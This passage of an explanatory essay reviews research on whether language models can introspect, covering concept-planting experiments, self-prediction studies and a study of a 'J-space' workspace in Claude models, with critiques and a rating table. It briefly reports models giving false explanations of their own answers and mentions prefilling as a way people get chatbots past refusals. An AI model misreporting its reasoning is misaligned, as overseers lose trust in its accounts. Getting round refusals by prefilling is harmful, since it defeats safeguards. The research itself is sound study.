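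A tester could separate these explanations by forking the conversation, then asking in one copy whether the model meant to say "bread" and in the other whether the sentence has anything to do with bread. If planting the concept changed both answers equally, the model might only be misreading the sentence. If it changed the first answer much more, the state would look more like a record of what the model was about to say.

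One reply can contain both a report that depends on a retained state and an explanation composed on the spot. When Opus 4.1 accepted the word, it made up a reason for having thought of it. In one of the two printed examples, the reason was so strange that the model backed away from it. The acceptance depended on a state left from earlier in the conversation, but the reason did not, because the real cause was Lindsey's intervention. Moscovitch's patient HW likewise knew how many children he had but invented a story that he had adopted them.

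The acceptance was also false, or at least misleading, since the experimenter had written the word. A report can be causally linked to an earlier state and still be inaccurate, so Lindsey requires both accuracy and a causal link before he counts a report as introspective. He also requires that the report doesn't depend on the model reading its own output, and that the model represents the state as its own before putting it into words. He has only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement.

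Nobody plants concepts in an ordinary conversation, so concluding that models normally check their replies in this way requires a further inference. Lindsey suggests that they might have learned to do so because it helps them detect prefilling, which people use to get chatbots to comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. A model could detect prefilling by comparing the words in its reply with its own earlier predictions. He thinks an attention head could make the comparison, with the word in the reply as the query and the earlier prediction as the key.

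The effect was strongest when Lindsey planted the concept slightly more than halfway through the layers of Opus 4.1. The model detected planted thoughts best when they were planted about two-thirds of the way through, but planting at that depth had no effect on the disowned word. The two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms, so a model could have one without the other.

### Does a model know itself better than an outsider could?

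Other researchers have compared a model's self-reports with what a similar model could work out about it. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on grammar and word prediction, where researchers can measure a model's knowledge directly. If a model gives "The keys are on the table" a higher probability than "The keys is on the table", it has some grasp of the rule, regardless of how it answers when asked.

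If a model consults its own knowledge when asked "Is this sentence grammatical?", its answers should match its own probabilities more closely than they match those of an almost identical model. Song and colleagues found no evidence of this. The models did well both when the researchers asked them and when the researchers measured their probabilities, so accuracy alone could have been mistaken for introspection.

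*Looking Inward*, by contrast, seems to support introspection, because its models predicted their own replies better than other models trained on the same data could. Song and colleagues explain this by similarity. The more alike two models are, the better one predicts the other, and a model is most like itself. Lindsey also thinks the result is not quite introspection. He prefers to call it self-modelling, because the models predicted how they would behave in some situation rather than reporting the state they were in.

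The two findings may be compatible, because the models in *Looking Inward* were trained to predict their own behaviour, while Song and colleagues questioned theirs without such training. The similarity objection is still strong, though, and it applies to any study that compares a model only with quite different ones.

Models' explanations of their own answers are often wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a 2023 experiment in which the right answer came first in every multiple-choice example in the prompt. Models picked up the pattern and chose the first option, but generally gave other reasons. In other tests, models used hints hidden in the prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces. Psychologists found something similar in people in the 1970s, so these failures aren't unique to models.

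### Finding a workspace

Lindsey's experiments do not show how a planted concept reaches the part of the model that produces the report. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, including Lindsey, proposed an answer in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They borrowed the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, the brain contains many specialised processes that mostly work separately. Information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when it enters a shared workspace of limited capacity that many of these processes can read.

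To look for something similar, the researchers developed the Jacobian lens, which identifies what an activation disposes a model to say, now or later. Let *h* be the activation at one layer and *h*′ an activation in the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The researchers measured how much a small change in *h* changes *h*′, and averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

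*J* = average of ∂*h*′/∂*h*

This gives one table of numbers, *J*, for each layer. To read a new activation, they multiply it by *J* and then apply *W*, the table that the model itself uses to turn its last activation into a score for every token:

scores = *WJh*

The lens also rescales the activation before applying *W*. The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words. The averaging matters because it picks out what an activation tends to make the model say in general, not just in the current prompt. Unlike an ordinary probe, the lens isn't trained on labels, so it can't succeed by memorising them.

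The lens picks out patterns that the researchers call the J-space. At most about 10% of the variation in a model's activations lies in this space, and typically only about 25 of its token patterns are active at once. The researchers tested whether the J-space has five properties of a workspace. The table gives an example of each, mostly from Claude Sonnet 4.5. To replace one word with another, the researchers swapped the two words' patterns in the activations and left everything else unchanged.

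| Property | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Asked the model to think of a sport, then replaced "soccer" with "rugby" | It named rugby |
| Deliberate control | Told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence | The lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven" |
| Internal reasoning | Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and replaced "spider" with "ant" | The answer changed from 8 to 6 |
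| Flexible use | Replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about the capital, language and continent | The answers became correct for China |
| Selectivity | Showed it a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" | It called the passage French but continued it in Spanish |

Results were more mixed in larger tests. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated intermediate step, replacing that step produced the expected answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with Haiku 4.5. Tests of flexible use succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement.

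They also tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. They split each concept's pattern into a part inside the J-space, which made up only 6–7% of the pattern's variance, and the remainder. Replacing just the J-space part put the new word among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for replacing the remainder at the same strength. When they held the J-space at its normal values, replacing the remainder had no effect.

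### What happens without it

In another experiment, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space patterns at each position, except those for words the model was about to say. In the heaviest version, the model's accuracy on questions with an unstated step fell almost to zero, but it could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions about general knowledge.

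This is only a single dissociation, so the impaired tasks may just be harder. The Spanish example is better evidence. Naming the language of a passage is surely no harder than continuing it fluently, yet changing one pattern changed the language the model named without affecting its fluency. The same result held across eight passages. A double dissociation would also need a manipulation that disrupts the fluent Spanish but leaves the model able to name the language and reason about it.

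Anthropic oversimplifies in its short summary when it says that, without its J-space, Claude "still interacted normally, but lost its higher-order cognitive functions". Translation and sonnet writing also got worse, although both might pass for ordinary fluent writing. The model did much better on maths problems when it could write out the steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

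### What the workspace retains

One workspace experiment connects directly to planted thoughts. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a version of Lindsey's prompt and started its reply with a claim to have detected a thought, although they had planted nothing. The model was most likely to name "elephant", a word the lens had already shown while the model was still reading the user's question.

When the researchers planted a different pattern, such as "lightning", over the user's question, the model named that concept in most trials. It did not say "lightning" elsewhere in its reply. The researchers then disabled the 1% of attention heads that seemed to specialise in carrying J-space content from one position to another. The model's rate of reporting the planted concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers did not lower the rate.

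Shkolnikov's experiment did not settle whether a model's activations can favour one secret before anyone asks for it. Here the activations did favour a word in advance, although the task and model were different. The word was a default, like "planet" in Hangman. A model's claim to have something in mind may therefore reflect an internal state even if the model has not chosen anything.

The J-space does not seem to hold its contents for long. When the model read a list of 80 unrelated words, the J-space held only about six of the words read so far at any comma. When a list of animals switched to colours, most of the animals were gone from the J-space after a single colour. The earlier words were still in the context window, where attention could retrieve them. The J-space therefore looks more like what psychologists call working memory than a record of past events.

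The J-space may still help a model connect events separated by other text. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a collection invited by Anthropic, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache describe a preliminary test. The model sees sequences in which, for example, "river" always comes last if "violin" came first. Removing the J-space contents made the model worse at completing a sequence when other words came between the two, but not when they were adjacent. This too is a single dissociation, so the result may only reflect that longer gaps are harder.

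### Criticism of the workspace claim

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory that inspired the study, regard the result as a landmark but also list differences between the model and the brain. Signals in the brain's workspace circulate in loops, whereas a transformer passes them through its layers once for each token. They also say the model lacks an enduring episodic memory, because a conversation leaves no lasting change in its connections.

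In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache also objected that the study had not shown "ignition", the abrupt, all-or-nothing way in which information enters the human workspace. The researchers then fed the model blends of two country names. In the early layers, the activations varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, they settled close to the activations for one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as progress but still say ignition has not been fully demonstrated.

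Patrick Butlin and three colleagues who study AI consciousness make a more basic objection in the same collection. They separate three claims: that some of a model's representations are available for report and reasoning, that these form one unified stream, and that this stream has the full structure described by global workspace theory. They find strong evidence for the first claim but only suggestive evidence for the second. The theory also requires specialised modules that all receive what the workspace broadcasts, and the study did not establish that the model has them.

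Their doubt about unity comes partly from the lens itself. It selects patterns that strongly affect a model's output, so it isn't surprising that these patterns have wide effects inside the model. They could have those effects through many separate mechanisms. The lens also works one token at a time. It counts "dog", "Dog" and the French "chien" separately and may miss "sheepdog", so 25 active tokens may not represent 25 different ideas.

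Outsiders can't run these experiments on Claude, but they can try them on open models. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, contributed a commentary that includes an independent replication, on an open model, of some of the findings. Hugging Face's *J-Space* also reproduces a small example.

### Access is not the same as experience

In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. Information is access conscious if a system can use it freely to reason and to control what it does and says. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, or what it feels like to be in a state. The workspace study concerns access, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on experience. Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from his results.

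Researchers disagree about how much this distinction matters. Dehaene and Naccache expect the apparent mystery of subjective experience to fade once scientists understand the processing in enough detail. Butlin and colleagues call the study the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models from research on the models' internal mechanisms, but they remain highly uncertain whether the models experience anything.

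In one experiment, researchers removed J-space content while Claude described its stream of consciousness, and Claude used far less of the language of feeling and sensation. The same thing happened when it described a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The J-space therefore helps the model write about experience, whether its own or anyone else's. This identifies a cause of the wording of Claude's reports about its own experience but provides no evidence that they are true.

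### Rating the two bodies of work

| Line of evidence | Introspection | Global workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Double dissociation | Partial: planting a concept changes reports about thoughts but leaves the model able to copy text | Partial: replacing a language changes its name but not the fluent continuation |
| Held-out consistency | Modest: reports match a planted word that the text doesn't reveal, in about a fifth of trials | Modest: one replacement can change the answers to several separate questions, but often fails |
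| Probe | Weak: Lindsey did not identify an internal representation of the model noticing its own state | Good, within the limits of a method that reads single tokens |
| Ablation or patching | Strong for the disowned word, less so for naming a planted thought | Strong, with controls for random changes and for activity outside the J-space |

The strongest evidence in both the introspection and the global workspace research comes from changing a model's state and observing its report change with it, which is where the therapy interviews were weakest. The gaming problem is also smaller here, as it is for other tests of arbitrary details. But the two lines of research are less independent than their separate columns suggest. They come largely from the same group, represent concepts in closely related ways, and put models into states that may never arise in ordinary use.

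Held-out consistency would be the easiest line of evidence to strengthen. An experimenter could plant "piano" early in a conversation, stop the intervention, and fork the conversation before the model replies. She could then ask one copy whether the thought was about something alive, another whether it was about something that makes a sound, and a third whether it was about something that fits in a pocket. A model that only detected unusual activity could not give the right answers, and a model that defaulted to a concept such as "elephant" would get at least the first question wrong.
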